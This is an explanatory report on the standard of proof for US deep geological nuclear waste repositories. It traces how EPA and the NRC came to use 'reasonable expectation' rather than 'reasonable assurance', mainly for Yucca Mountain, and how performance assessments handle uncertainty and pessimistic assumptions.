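# Reasonable expectation and converging arguments as the standard of proof for nuclear waste repositories

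## What has to be shown before a nuclear waste repository is sealed?

A deep geological repository is a network of tunnels, typically 200 to 1,000 meters underground, in which a country intends to leave its most radioactive waste permanently. Once the operator has filled and sealed the tunnels, the containers and the surrounding rock must hold the waste back, without maintenance, for longer than recorded history. Because nobody can watch a repository for that long, observation cannot prove that it is safe. US regulators ask instead for a "reasonable expectation" that it will stay within legal limits, and international guidance calls for several kinds of argument that support the same conclusion.

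No country yet has a permanent repository for spent fuel from power reactors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Waste Storage Sites in the United States* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. Finland is the closest to having one. It licensed its repository in October 2026 and is preparing to open it, according to Joule Post's *95,000 Tons of Spent Nuclear Fuel Sit in Pools and Casks* (2026).

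### The waste and its barriers

A US repository would hold spent nuclear fuel and high-level waste. Spent fuel is uranium fuel that has run in a reactor until it can no longer sustain a chain reaction economically. By then it also contains plutonium and other highly radioactive products. Power plants cool it in pools of water for some years, and most then move it into dry casks on site. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026), the United States had about 99,000 metric tons of spent fuel from power plants in May 2026 and adds about 2,200 tons a year. High-level waste is mostly radioactive liquid from making material for nuclear weapons. The US Department of Energy (DOE) keeps most of it in underground tanks and has turned some into glass for disposal.

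Water is mainly what could bring this material back to people. US rules define a barrier as anything that stops or substantially slows the movement of water or radionuclides (radioactive atoms) out of the repository. At Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the only site Congress has authorized, the tunnels would lie in dry volcanic rock above the water table. Rain would have to seep down through that rock, get past metal drip shields and corrode a waste package before it touched any waste. It would then have to dissolve the waste and carry it down to the groundwater. On the way, some radionuclides would stick to mineral surfaces, and some would drift out of the cracks where water flows and into the pores of the solid rock.

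Delay helps because radionuclides decay, but it helps much more with those that decay quickly. Cesium-137 loses half its radioactivity every 30 years, so about a millionth of it remains after a barrier has held it for 600 years. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so three-quarters of it remains even after 10,000 years.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US nuclear facilities, requires both natural and engineered barriers at Yucca Mountain. It explains why in *Technical Criteria*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). The two kinds of barrier roughly make up for each other's weaknesses. The geologic record reaches back thousands to millions of years, but geologists have to interpret it and much of it is uncertain. Engineers can specify a metal container far more precisely than anyone can describe a mountain, but apart from a few archaeological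 and natural examples, they have little experience of how complex structures behave beyond a few hundred years.

Guards and fences cannot protect a repository for as long as the waste needs isolation. According to the Congressional Research Service, spent fuel must be isolated for up to a million years, while the United States is about 250 years old and writing about 5,000. Institutions can also fail within decades. At Asse II, a German salt mine that received radioactive waste from 1967 to 1978, contaminated brine was leaking by 1988, but the operators did not report it until 2008.

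DOE would still mark the Yucca Mountain site, keep records and control the land. But the NRC holds that nobody can make scientifically sound forecasts of how long such controls will last, so it does not let DOE assign a probability to people someday drilling into the repository. DOE must assume that they do. In the prescribed scenario, a crew drilling for groundwater goes through a corroded waste package and does not carefully seal the hole. DOE has to show that the resulting dose stays within the limits.

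### Dose

Radiation dose is the usual measure of harm. Its unit, the sievert, expresses the energy radiation deposits in the body, weighted for the type of radiation and the sensitivity of the organs it reaches. One sievert is a very large dose, so most figures are in millisieverts (mSv), or thousandths of a sievert. US rules also use the millirem, and 1 mSv equals 100 millirem.

A chest X-ray gives roughly 0.1 mSv. A person in the United States receives about 3 mSv a year from natural sources such as radon gas and cosmic rays. Nuclear workers may receive up to 50 mSv a year. Employers must train anyone they expect to receive more than 1 mSv in a year and must monitor individual workers' doses above 5 mSv, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's (2026) account of a proposed overhaul of US radiation rules. NRC officials say the overhaul leaves the dose limits unchanged.

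The limits for Yucca Mountain are low by comparison. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule, *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (eCFR, 2001), limits a person's dose from repository releases to 0.15 mSv (15 millirem) a year for the first 10,000 years after disposal, and to 1 mSv (100 millirem) a year from then until a million years after disposal. The annual dose includes radiation from outside the body during the year, plus all the dose that radionuclides swallowed or inhaled that year will deliver afterward.

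The rule defines this person as a hypothetical "reasonably maximally exposed individual" who lives above the most contaminated part of the groundwater, has the diet and habits of today's residents of the nearby town of Amargosa Valley, and drinks two liters of well water a day.

### How analysts calculate a dose nobody can measure

The dose figures for a sealed repository come from a performance assessment, a computer analysis of the ways the repository may evolve, how likely each one is, and what releases or doses would result.

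Analysts begin by listing everything that might matter, whether helpful or harmful: features such as a fault in the rock, events such as an earthquake, and processes such as corrosion. They then shorten the list. For Yucca Mountain, they may leave out events with less than one chance in 10,000 of occurring over 10,000 years, which is one chance in 100 million per year.

They build scenarios from what remains. In one, no disruptive event occurs and the packages slowly corrode. In others, earthquakes damage the packages or molten rock rises through the tunnels. For each scenario, they use a chain of models to trace the waste outward. One model estimates when packages fail and how much waste escapes, another estimates how fast groundwater carries it and how much the rock retains, and the last estimates how much reaches the hypothetical person through drinking water, food and air.

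Many inputs to these models are uncertain. For example, nobody has measured how fast a metal corrodes over 50,000 years, so analysts give the corrosion rate a range of plausible values. They do the same for the other uncertain inputs and run the whole chain many times with different combinations. This produces a range of possible doses for each future year. Under EPA's rule, the NRC compares the average of the projected doses with the limit.

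The calculated dose weights each scenario by its probability. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an eruption through the repository will have happened by some future year, and that it would give the exposed person 10 mSv in that year. The eruption then adds 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 mSv to the calculated dose, which is small compared with a limit of 0.15 mSv. The person would actually receive either 10 mSv or nothing from the eruption, so the calculated dose is a probability-weighted average and does not predict the dose a future resident will receive.

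A model can also be wrong in ways that the spread of its results does not reveal. If the analysts have misunderstood how water moves through the mountain, every run will contain the same mistake. This is one reason why a performance assessment is only part of a safety case, the collected evidence, analyses and arguments offered to show that a repository is safe enough. The safety case also includes the field and laboratory tests behind the models, the reasons for choosing the site and the design, and evidence from natural analogues, which are places where similar processes have occurred naturally. At Oklo in Gabon, uranium deposits sustained nuclear reactions almost two billion years ago, and the plutonium they produced hardly moved.

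US rules allow this kind of evidence. The NRC's criteria, as published in the eCFR, accept that the models will rest on limited data, which expert judgment may supplement. They also allow the Commission to add qualitative judgments to the numbers, such as how much the barriers differ. A single mistake is less likely to undermine all the barriers if they are different; for example, an error about how fast a metal corrodes does not change how strongly plutonium binds to rock.

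### The limit and the standard of proof

The law limits the radiation dose a repository may cause, for example to 0.15 mSv a year. A separate standard of proof sets how sure the regulator must be that the repository will stay within that limit. Criminal law similarly separates the definition of theft from the requirement that a jury be convinced "beyond reasonable doubt" before it convicts.

Reasonable expectation is a standard of proof, separate from the dose limit. Suppose DOE's calculations give an average dose of 0.02 mSv, but a few runs exceed 0.15 mSv. People may agree on the limit and still disagree about whether DOE has shown that the repository will meet it. Lowering the limit would not settle that disagreement, because the regulator would still have to decide how to treat the high-dose runs and how far to trust the model.

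EPA's Yucca Mountain rule, in the eCFR text, sets the same dose limit, 0.15 mSv a year, for waste in storage while the site is operating and for the first 10,000 years after disposal, but it requires different proof for each. During storage, DOE must show that normal operations "will and do" comply, which inspectors can check with instruments. For disposal, DOE must show a reasonable expectation of compliance. After 10,000 years, the limit rises to 1 mSv a year, but the standard of proof remains reasonable expectation.

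The NRC's rule applies two standards to a single construction decision. The Commission must find "reasonable assurance", a phrase from reactor licensing, that the repository will be safe in the years before closure. It also considers whether there is a reasonable expectation that the site and design will meet the limits after closure.

### Who decides, and under which rules

EPA sets the public health standards, DOE applies for the license and would build and run the repository, and the NRC writes the licensing rules that put EPA's standards into effect and judges the application. Congress set up this arrangement for Yucca Mountain in the Energy Policy Act of 1992. The act directed EPA to commission advice from the National Academy of Sciences and then write standards for the site, according to EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, NV* (2001).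 It also directed the NRC to make its requirements consistent with EPA's, according to NRC's *Disposal of High-Level Radioactive Wastes in a Proposed Geologic Repository* (2001).

Under eCFR's *Disposal of High-Level Radioactive Wastes in a Geologic Repository at Yucca Mountain* (2001), DOE may not begin construction without the NRC's authorization, and the NRC already considers the period after closure in that decision. DOE then needs a license to bring in waste. It must design the repository so that the waste can be removed at any time up to 50 years after the first emplacement, unless the NRC approves a different period. Meanwhile, it runs tests, called performance confirmation, to check whether the rock and the packages behave as DOE assumed in its application. These tests end at permanent closure, as does the planned opportunity to find an error and remove the waste. Before closure,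 DOE must give the NRC an updated assessment and apply to amend its license.

Four sets of regulations come up repeatedly, each named by its title and part in the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR). Title 40 contains EPA's rules, and title 10 contains the NRC's.

| Rule | Agency | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 40 CFR 191 | EPA | General standards for disposal, for sites other than Yucca Mountain |
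| 40 CFR 197 | EPA | Standards for Yucca Mountain only |
| 10 CFR 60 | NRC | General licensing rules for repositories, for sites other than Yucca Mountain |
| 10 CFR 63 | NRC | Licensing rules for Yucca Mountain only |

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), a US repository that is already operating, does not follow the usual division of responsibilities among agencies. It lies 655 meters down in a salt bed near Carlsbad, New Mexico, and takes transuranic waste, which is material from weapons production contaminated with plutonium and other elements heavier than uranium. DOE runs WIPP without an NRC license, and EPA itself certified that it met the Part 191 standards. The first waste went underground in 1999.

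Yucca Mountain has no waste and no construction permit. DOE applied for one in 2008, the Obama administration then halted the project, and Congress has appropriated no new money for it since fiscal year 2010. NRC staff nevertheless finished their safety review in 2015. They found that the repository would meet the applicable standards, but advised against authorizing construction until DOE had settled the land and water rights and the environmental review was complete. Yucca Mountain remains the only candidate site authorized by law, as the Congressional Research Service noted in August 2026.

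Political attention has shifted away from Yucca Mountain. *Leaked document reveals White House nuclear waste plan* (Northey and Camacho, 2026) reported in July that the Trump administration wants to put waste in states that volunteer for it. DOE had invited states in January to host nuclear campuses that could include disposal sites. Twenty-six applied, and DOE chose Idaho, Louisiana, Oklahoma, Tennessee and Utah as finalists. In August, Nevada's senators prepared a bill to rule out Yucca Mountain permanently, according to *Nevada senators re-up Yucca Mountain repeal* (Portuondo, 2026). The NRC had also abandoned a security rule in February that it proposed in 2007 for a Part 63 repository, according to *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel* (Nuclear News, 2026).

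Part 191 and Part 60, rather than the two Yucca Mountain rules, would apply to a repository in any of the five states, unless the agencies replace them first. Part 60 was still in effect in June 2026, according to eCFR's *Disposal of High-Level Radioactive Wastes in Geologic Repositories*.

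## Why did US regulators drop reasonable assurance for long-term disposal?

In the early 1980s, while writing the two general rules, Part 191 and Part 60, US regulators first had to decide what would count as proof of long-term safety. EPA chose "reasonable expectation" in 1985. The NRC kept "reasonable assurance", its phrase from reactor licensing, until 2001, when it dropped the phrase only for the post-closure period at Yucca Mountain.

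### The 1982 proposal and its critics

EPA proposed Part 191 in December 1982. For disposal, the proposal capped the total radioactivity that could escape from a repository over 10,000 years, rather than the dose to any individual. EPA set the cap so that the waste from 100,000 metric tons of reactor fuel would cause no more than 1,000 premature cancer deaths in that time. EPA explained in the Federal Register (1985) that this was comparable to the risk people would have faced from the uranium ore if nobody had mined it. The comparison was loose, since EPA's estimates for unmined ore ranged from 10 to 100,000 deaths.

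According to NRC staff slides by Miller, Knapp and Wolf (1985), *Staff Position on New EPA Standard*, the chance of exceeding the cap over 10,000 years had to be less than 1 in 100, and the chance of exceeding ten times the cap had to be less than 1 in 10,000. To show this, DOE would have had to estimate how likely each damaging event was, including rare ones such as movement on a fault, and then combine the estimates.

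The NRC doubted that anyone could calculate a repository's risks precisely enough for a license hearing, and had been telling EPA so since 1978. *Report on the Environmental Protection Agency's Environmental Standards for High-Level Radioactive Waste* (Dircks, 1985), a briefing paper for the NRC's commissioners, enclosed two of the early letters. In the first, Robert Minogue, the NRC's director of standards development, accepted that risk calculations could give useful insight. He did not want a license to depend on them, because experts disagreed about the methods, the results depended heavily on the data, and the statistical uncertainty was too great for rare events.

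Joseph Hendrie, then NRC chairman, wrote the second letter in June 1979, about an early EPA draft that used probabilities as low as one in a million over 10,000 years. He worried that the NRC might refuse to license even a repository with all the right engineered barriers at an ideal site, because geologists could not predict repository failures well enough for DOE to persuade the regulator.

In its formal comments of May 1983, the NRC asked EPA to replace the numerical probabilities with words. Releases would count as "reasonably foreseeable" if the events causing them were reasonably likely, judging by the geologic record of roughly the last two million years. The NRC did not object to the release limits. Its staff and contractors had modeled hypothetical repositories in basalt, volcanic tuff and salt, and most of the calculated releases stayed within the limits. The few that exceeded them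 came from very pessimistic input values.

EPA also asked its Science Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts, to review the technical basis of the proposal. A subcommittee held nine public meetings in 1983 and completed its *Report on the Review of Proposed Environmental Standards* in January 1984. Unlike the NRC, the subcommittee strongly supported numerical probabilities, but it wanted much less restrictive ones. It also recommended making the level of protection at least ten times less strict, because society accepts larger risks from other activities and because uncertainties over thousands of years could make compliance hard to demonstrate.

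The subcommittee supported probabilities on the condition that EPA was sure the test was "practical to meet" and would not create serious legal or other obstacles to licensing. Miller and colleagues summarized this advice as a choice for EPA between demonstrating that the numerical test was practical and adopting the NRC's qualitative language.

### The 1985 rule and the paragraph EPA borrowed

EPA issued the final rule in September 1985, after missing a deadline set by Congress and settling a lawsuit over the delay. Critics had suggested allowing more risk or removing the numerical probabilities. EPA kept both the target of 1,000 deaths and the probabilities, but made the probabilities ten times more lenient, at 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000. It also revised its estimates of how much harm a given release would do. As a result, the permitted releases rose nearly tenfold on average, according to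 Dircks.

EPA then changed the standard of proof by adding a paragraph, 40 CFR 191.13(b), about what DOE would have to show. It explained in the Federal Register that this paragraph and more detailed guidance were its response to the Board's concern about uncertainty, and that it had chosen them over relaxing the level of protection.

Most of the wording came from the NRC. In its May 1983 comments, the NRC sent EPA a passage from its forthcoming Part 60 rule, which it published that June. EPA acknowledged that it had modeled its paragraph on one in Part 60, and Dircks told the commissioners that the new text "conforms closely" to theirs. The table compares the NRC's text, from the eCFR, with EPA's *Containment requirements* (2006), an official printing of the 1985 paragraph.

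| Point | NRC, 10 CFR 60.101(a)(2) | EPA, 40 CFR 191.13(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | Nobody expects "complete assurance" | Assessments "need not provide complete assurance" |
| Uncertainty | "there will inevitably be greater uncertainties" | "there will inevitably be substantial uncertainties" |
| Proof of future performance | "not to be had in the ordinary sense of the word" | The same words |
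| Basis for the decision | "the record before the Commission" | "the record before the implementing agency" |
| What DOE must provide | "reasonable assurance, making allowance for the time period, hazards, and uncertainties involved" | "a reasonable expectation" |

The NRC's text then lists the evidence the agency expects, such as accelerated tests, computer models, field measurements and natural analogues. EPA's paragraph has no such list. The NRC also used one phrase for the whole life of a repository and made allowances for the distant future, whereas EPA used different phrases for storage and disposal. Part 191, as published by the legal database Lexaris, requires "reasonable assurance" that doses will stay within the limits while waste is in storage at facilities the NRC regulates, and applies "reasonable expectation" to disposal.

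Although the two paragraphs were so alike, EPA changed the phrase in 1985 because, it said, people had come to associate "reasonable assurance" with a level of confidence that might not suit projections over thousands of years. EPA said its intent was similar to the NRC's, and it did not claim that the NRC's paragraph itself required too much.

When the NRC published Part 60 in the Federal Register (1983), it explained what it meant by "reasonable assurance". The performance assessment would have to show that the repository was unlikely to exceed EPA's standard. The assessment would also have to be "sufficiently conservative", meaning that it leaned toward overstating the harm, and its limitations would have to be understood well enough for the NRC to trust that the repository would perform as predicted.

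The NRC's draft had required waste packages to contain all radionuclides for 1,000 years, and some commenters objected that nobody could demonstrate this. The NRC replied that its standard of proof would not place an "impossible burden" on DOE. It still softened the requirement to "substantially complete" containment for a period that would normally be between 300 and 1,000 years.

A regulator that wanted the worst value for every input would have had little reason to make these allowances, although "sufficiently conservative" leaves room for argument about how conservative to be.

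The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert panel that advises the NRC, disliked using the standard of proof to make a strict rule workable. According to Miller and colleagues, the committee considered EPA's standard overly restrictive and did not think lenient enforcement was a proper remedy. The NRC staff answered that EPA's revisions were not meant to authorize leniency. The staff thought the NRC could apply the standard without drawn-out reviews and hearings.

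EPA's 1985 rule also contained "assurance requirements", which were precautions in case the projections turned out to be wrong. They included several different types of barrier, monitoring after disposal, and a design that would let people recover most of the waste. The NRC objected that EPA had authority to set limits, but that deciding how to implement them was the NRC's job. The agencies agreed that the NRC would write equivalent precautions into Part 60, so EPA's version would apply only to sites the NRC did not license. The question of how authority was divided between the two agencies came up again over Yucca Mountain.

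### Two new rules for Yucca Mountain

Part 191 originally covered Yucca Mountain as well. In 1992, Congress exempted the site from Part 191's disposal standards and ordered separate standards for it, so the agencies had to settle the standard of proof a second time.

By then EPA had some experience with reasonable expectation. A federal appeals court had accepted the standard in 1987, and EPA's *Criteria for the Certification and Recertification of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (1998) certified that WIPP would comply with Part 191. No deep repository had yet gone through an approval process under reasonable assurance.

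The NRC nevertheless published its proposal in February 1999, six months before EPA proposed its standards. NRC (2001) explained that the law would give it only one year to revise its rules after EPA finished, and that DOE might apply for a license as early as 2002. The proposal used "reasonable assurance" for both the operating period and the period after closure.

EPA objected in its comments that reasonable assurance, though suited to nuclear power plants and other operating facilities, had acquired a connotation that could lead analysts to choose worst-case values for important parameters. At Yucca Mountain, these parameters would include how much rain falls, how much of it seeps into the tunnels and how water moves through the rock above the water table. If analysts were equally pessimistic about the waste packages and other engineered barriers, the NRC would base its decision on a situation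 with little or no chance of occurring.

For example, suppose the dose depends on five independent inputs, and analysts set each one at a value so bad that there is only a 1 in 20 chance of the truth being as bad or worse. Each choice looks like ordinary caution, but the chance that all five are that bad together is (1/20)⁵, or 1 in 3.2 million.

EPA also argued that requiring worst-case proof would in effect tighten the dose limit. If the worst-case dose from a repository were ten times the average, DOE would have to keep the average below 0.015 mSv a year to keep the worst case below the limit of 0.15 mSv. Congress had given EPA the job of setting the limit, so EPA did not want the NRC to tighten it through the standard of proof. EPA added that worst-case proof would conflict with the National Academy of Sciences' recommendation to use "cautious, but reasonable" assumptions.

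This argument is sound if reasonable assurance means worst-case values. EPA's evidence for this meaning was the phrase's connotation, which the NRC disputed. Another commenter gave EPA some support by reporting that most people in the field considered reasonable assurance the stricter of the two standards. The commenter asked the NRC to say so explicitly if it thought the two phrases meant the same thing for waste disposal.

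### Why a repository differs from a reactor

EPA gave its fullest argument for dropping "reasonable assurance" in its final Yucca Mountain standards of June 2001 (EPA 2001). It began with the phrase's origin in NRC reactor licensing. A reactor is an engineered system that operates for decades. The NRC relies on predictions of the plant's behavior when it grants a license, but operators and inspectors then watch the plant run. If a prediction is wrong, they can detect the error and respond.

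After a repository closes, analysts cannot check how its metal, rock and water will interact over many thousands of years. The surroundings will also change, so a model may need to include a wetter climate or different groundwater flow, and analysts cannot confirm those future conditions either.

DOE's tests and its option to remove the waste both end when the repository closes, and even 100 years of tests would cover only 1 percent of a 10,000-year projection.

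EPA concluded that the standard of proof must account for these limits. A regulator should not "hold out the prospect of a greater degree of 'proof'" than anyone can actually obtain. A regulator that does so must either reject every repository or pretend that calculated results are observations.

The contrast is a good reason to judge post-closure safety differently, but a weaker reason to replace the phrase "reasonable assurance", because the NRC had already conceded in its 1983 text that proof in the ordinary sense was unavailable. The NRC had also used the phrase outside reactor licensing, for dismantling nuclear facilities and burying waste at shallow depth. EPA acknowledged this but replied that neither task was as complex as disposal at Yucca Mountain. The new phrase could still discourage people from bringing the habits of reactor licensing to a repository hearing.

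The reactor comparison could also support the opposite conclusion, that if nobody can correct a mistake after closure, perhaps the regulator should demand more evidence before it. EPA's argument does not rule this out. It shows that confirmation by experience will never exist, but leaves open how much other evidence a regulator should require. EPA denied that it was accepting less rigorous science, and said that DOE would need a serious program of site studies and laboratory tests to understand the uncertainties.

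### What the NRC adopted in November 2001

Some commenters objected that the choice of phrase belonged to the NRC, which would judge DOE's application. EPA defended its right to put reasonable expectation in its standards, but said the NRC was free to adopt its own proposed approach as long as it included the elements of reasonable expectation that EPA had listed.

The NRC adopted EPA's phrase, "reasonable expectation," anyway when it issued Part 63 in November 2001, saying it wanted to avoid misunderstanding and be consistent with EPA's final standards. The change applied only to the limits for the period after closure. The NRC kept "reasonable assurance" for the operating period, as it did for other facilities that a licensee actively oversees and controls.

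The Commission did not accept EPA's account of the old phrase. It said reasonable assurance had never been meant to require extreme values for important parameters, or to require DOE to compare the dose limit with a high-end result, such as the 95th percentile of the calculated doses (the dose that 95 percent of the results fall below). The Commission said it would consider the full record whichever phrase the rule used. That record could include DOE's quality assurance, staff training and emergency plans as well as its calculations.

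The earlier record mostly supports the NRC. In 1983 the NRC asked for a low likelihood of exceeding the standard, a much weaker requirement than no failures under the worst assumptions. It also judged EPA's proposed release limits achievable, even though some of its own model runs with very pessimistic inputs exceeded them. But it asked for a "sufficiently conservative" assessment without saying how conservative, so EPA had some reason to want clearer instructions.

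10 CFR 63.101, as reproduced on FindLaw, calls for analysts to study the full range of reasonable values for each parameter rather than only the extremes, which directly addresses EPA's complaint. Much of the rest is the NRC's language from 1983. The Commission kept the clause about making allowance for the time period, hazards and uncertainties, but replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable expectation."

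EPA had been using reasonable expectation for disposal since 1985, and reasonable assurance still applies to the operating period at Yucca Mountain, so US regulators did not replace one standard with the other in 2001. The NRC also left its general rule, Part 60, in place, adding only that it does not apply to Yucca Mountain. The version of Part 60 in FindLaw's *Purpose and nature of findings*, current to January 2025, still uses "reasonable assurance" for both operation and disposal.

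| Rule | Operating period | After closure |
|---|---|---|
| Part 60 (NRC, general) | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable assurance, with allowance for the long time period |
| Part 191 (EPA, general) | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable expectation |
| Part 63 (NRC, Yucca Mountain) | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable expectation |

The difference could matter again if DOE applies to build a repository in one of the five states it is now considering. Under the current general rules, EPA's standard would require a reasonable expectation that releases will stay within the limits, while the NRC would have to find reasonable assurance that the repository meets that standard. The NRC acknowledged in 2001 that its general rule, Part 60, would need updating before anyone used it for another site.

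## What does reasonable expectation require, and is it a weaker test?

EPA (section 197.14) and the NRC (section 63.304 of its Yucca Mountain rule) define reasonable expectation in nearly identical words. Under both definitions, it means that the NRC "is satisfied that compliance will be achieved based upon the full record before it," and both list four characteristics of the standard. Neither definition sets a required level of confidence, such as 90 or 95 percent. EPA explained in 2001 that it had left the NRC to decide "how much is enough."

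### The four characteristics

The standard requires less than absolute proof, because absolute proof about the distant future is impossible. Nobody has watched Alloy 22, the corrosion-resistant metal in DOE's waste packages, corrode for 10,000 years, but an opponent cannot defeat DOE's application just by pointing this out. DOE must still collect the evidence it can get. According to EPA's 2001 explanation, DOE should not try to save money or meet a schedule by using experts' estimates in place of field or laboratory studies that it could reasonably carry out. DOE's 1998 assessment of the site relied on experts' estimates of how fast the packages would corrode. In its next assessment, for the decision on whether to recommend the site, DOE replaced those estimates with values from a growing set of measurements.

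The standard also allows for the greater uncertainty of long-term projections. DOE may not assume that today's conditions will continue merely because they are the ones it can measure. For example, an economic assessment that EPA published with its 2001 rule described how DOE modeled seepage, the water that drips into the tunnels. In today's dry climate, water would drip on about 5 percent of the packages, at 10 to 20 liters a year each. DOE assumed that a wetter climate would begin 600 years after closure. Water would then drip on about 25 percent of the packages, at 100 to 200 liters a year each. EPA considered it reasonable to estimate future climates from past ones, but unreasonable to assume that they will be more extreme than anything in the past.

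Under the third characteristic, DOE may not leave out an important parameter simply because it is hard to quantify. When EPA proposed the standard in the Federal Register (1999), it contrasted corrosion rates, which laboratories can measure quite precisely, with the amount of water that will drip onto a package, which nobody can measure that precisely. DOE must still include the dripping water because a realistic dose estimate depends on it.

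This applies to helpful processes as well as harmful ones. Water that enters a breached package might take a long time to reach the waste, and would then dilute whatever dissolved. DOE left both effects out of its main calculations because it could not justify particular values for them. EPA estimated that including them could have cut the 10,000-year dose in the 1998 assessment by a factor of 10 to 100. However, DOE cannot assume a favorable value for a process without evidence. If the data do not show how well water mixes inside a package, the range of values has to include poor mixing.

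The last characteristic is that analysts should study the full range of defensible and reasonable values, not only the extremes. For example, DOE assumed that water dripping on a package would wet its entire surface, exposing all of it to corrosion. The surface is about 40 square meters, so 10 to 20 liters of water a year would have to spread into a film less than a millimeter thick. EPA thought that only drips landing on a narrow band along the top were likely to start corrosion.

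The full range still includes unfavorable values. Nuclear weapons tests in the 1950s and 1960s put chlorine-36, a radioactive form of chlorine, into the atmosphere, and scientists later found some of it in rock at the depth of the planned tunnels. Some rainwater had therefore moved down through the mountain in about 50 years. Only a small fraction of the samples contained this chlorine, and those came from near known fractures. EPA concluded that DOE's model should send a small part of the water down fast paths. Leaving the fast paths out would be unreasonable, and so would assuming that all the water takes them.

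### How pessimistic assumptions can mislead

Engineers often use a bounding analysis, choosing values they believe are at least as bad as the true ones. If the facility still meets the limit, they may not need to know the true values. Reasonable expectation allows this, but EPA asked for caution because combining many pessimistic assumptions can give a false picture of how a repository works.

The metal drip shields above the packages are an example. To see how much each barrier contributed, DOE gave one barrier at a time very unfavorable values and left the rest of the model unchanged. With such values, the drip shields failed much sooner but the calculated dose hardly changed, which made the shields look almost useless. EPA traced this result to DOE's pessimistic assumption, elsewhere in the model, that radionuclides could diffuse out of a breached package even with very little water around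 it. Under that assumption, keeping water away made little difference to the calculated dose.

Something similar happened with volcanic eruptions. DOE's model assumed that magma would completely destroy every package it touched and turn the waste into a fine powder. Varying the other uncertain inputs could hardly make this worse, so DOE found that they mattered little and that the dose depended mainly on how likely an eruption was. A research manager who relied on this result might fund more studies of the probability of eruptions and none of what magma does to a metal package. EPA thought that a more realistic model of that contact could reduce the dose by orders of magnitude, or even to zero.

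A pessimistic value may also not be pessimistic enough. EPA warned that if analysts do not fully understand the uncertainties, bounding analyses "may not be bounding at all." In 1988, DOE's plan for studying Yucca Mountain put the water soaking into the mountain at no more than 1 millimeter a year. The 1998 assessment put it at 8 to 40 millimeters, and the next one at 0.4 to 12. An analyst who had used the 1988 maximum as a cautious bound would probably have set it too low.

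A bound can also fail because it covers the wrong process. For example, a bound set at twice the fastest measured rate of general corrosion would not cover crevice corrosion, a local attack that DOE assumed in its 1998 assessment to be 25 times faster than general corrosion.

Sometimes a value that is cautious for one process is optimistic for another. The waste gives off heat, which speeds up corrosion but also keeps water away from the packages for longer. DOE considered both cooler and hotter designs for these reasons. Suppose that a package wall is 20 millimeters thick and starts to corrode only when water arrives. In a hot repository, water arrives in year 3,000 and removes 0.005 millimeters a year. In a cool one, it arrives in year 500 and removes 0.004 millimeters a year. (These numbers are invented.)

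| Assumption | Water arrives | Time to corrode through | Package fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | Year 3,000 | 4,000 years | Year 7,000 |
| Cool | Year 500 | 5,000 years | Year 5,500 |
| Cool for water, hot for corrosion | Year 500 | 4,000 years | Year 4,500 |

An analyst thinking only about corrosion would choose the hot case as the cautious one and miss the earlier failure in the cool case. Another analyst might choose the worse value for each process and conclude that the package fails in year 4,500. That estimate is cautious, but it assumes a repository that is hot and cool at the same time, and DOE might spend money redesigning the package for that impossible combination. Under reasonable expectation, an analyst would use the same temperature for both processes in each run and find that the package fails between years 5,500 and 7,000.

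### The full record

The NRC compares the average calculated dose with the limit, so a repository whose average dose is too high fails the test even if its training program is excellent. The rest of the record, such as the data behind the models, helps the NRC decide whether to believe the calculation.

Quality assurance can affect the dose directly. In its 1998 assessment, DOE assumed that one package would fail after 1,000 years because of something like a bad weld. According to EPA, that failure accounted for about half the dose calculated for year 10,000. The chance of a bad weld depends on how well the manufacturer makes and inspects the packages, so evidence about inspections helps in estimating the dose.

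DOE must also describe what each barrier can do and for how long, as NRC explained in 2001. No one can tell from the average dose alone whether a repository depends almost entirely on one barrier. The State of Nevada (1999) objected to the Yucca Mountain design partly because of such dependence. It argued that the rock could do little to isolate the waste, and that DOE was relying on long-lived containers to delay nearly all releases until after the first 10,000 years. EPA's economic assessment also found that DOE had come to rely mainly on engineered barriers, although in 1988 it had expected to rely mainly on the rock. NRC's rule sets no minimum performance for individual barriers, so the Commission has to judge from DOE's descriptions whether such dependence is acceptable.

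In a notice about their review plan in the Federal Register (2003), NRC staff said they would review the whole application but concentrate on the parts that matter most to safety, and run their own analyses where necessary.

### The charge that the standard is weaker

EPA gave critics some reason to think the standard was weaker. In its 1999 proposal, EPA described reasonable expectation as "less stringent" than the reasonable assurance that the NRC uses to license nuclear power plants. EPA had also told the NRC in June 1999 that it was unreasonable to hold projections over thousands of years to the "strict standards" applied to operating power plants. Some commenters concluded that EPA would accept less rigorous science.

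In 2001 EPA rejected the idea that reasonable expectation requires less rigorous proof than reasonable assurance. It said the standard was less stringent only in that nobody can check projections for a repository the way operators check those for a reactor. The two statements are consistent if "stringent" refers to how certain anyone can eventually become, and "rigorous" to the quality of the work. But EPA was comparing a repository with a reactor, and the commenters also needed to know how the two standards would differ for the same repository.

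The NRC said the analysis would be the same under either standard, since reasonable assurance did not require extreme values either. In a letter to EPA, NRC staff (1999) said that reasonable assurance came from the Atomic Energy Act's requirement of "adequate protection," that the Supreme Court had approved it in 1961, and that it was flexible enough for data with large uncertainties. Since 1995, the Commission's policy had been to make its risk analyses as realistic as practicable. Its proposed rule for Yucca Mountain, which used reasonable assurance, already compared the average dose with the limit.

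Nevada state officials preferred reasonable assurance because of its long history. They called reasonable expectation a "new, untried standard" that might imply less rigorous proof, and said the assessment of Yucca Mountain already involved enough uncertainty without a new legal test. Other commenters questioned EPA's authority to use reasonable expectation.

EPA answered both objections by pointing to the standard's record in court and at WIPP. Nevada's comments also weakened its claim that the standard was novel, because they asked for rules at Yucca Mountain at least consistent with WIPP's, which used reasonable expectation. Still, the phrase was new to the NRC, which would judge DOE's application.

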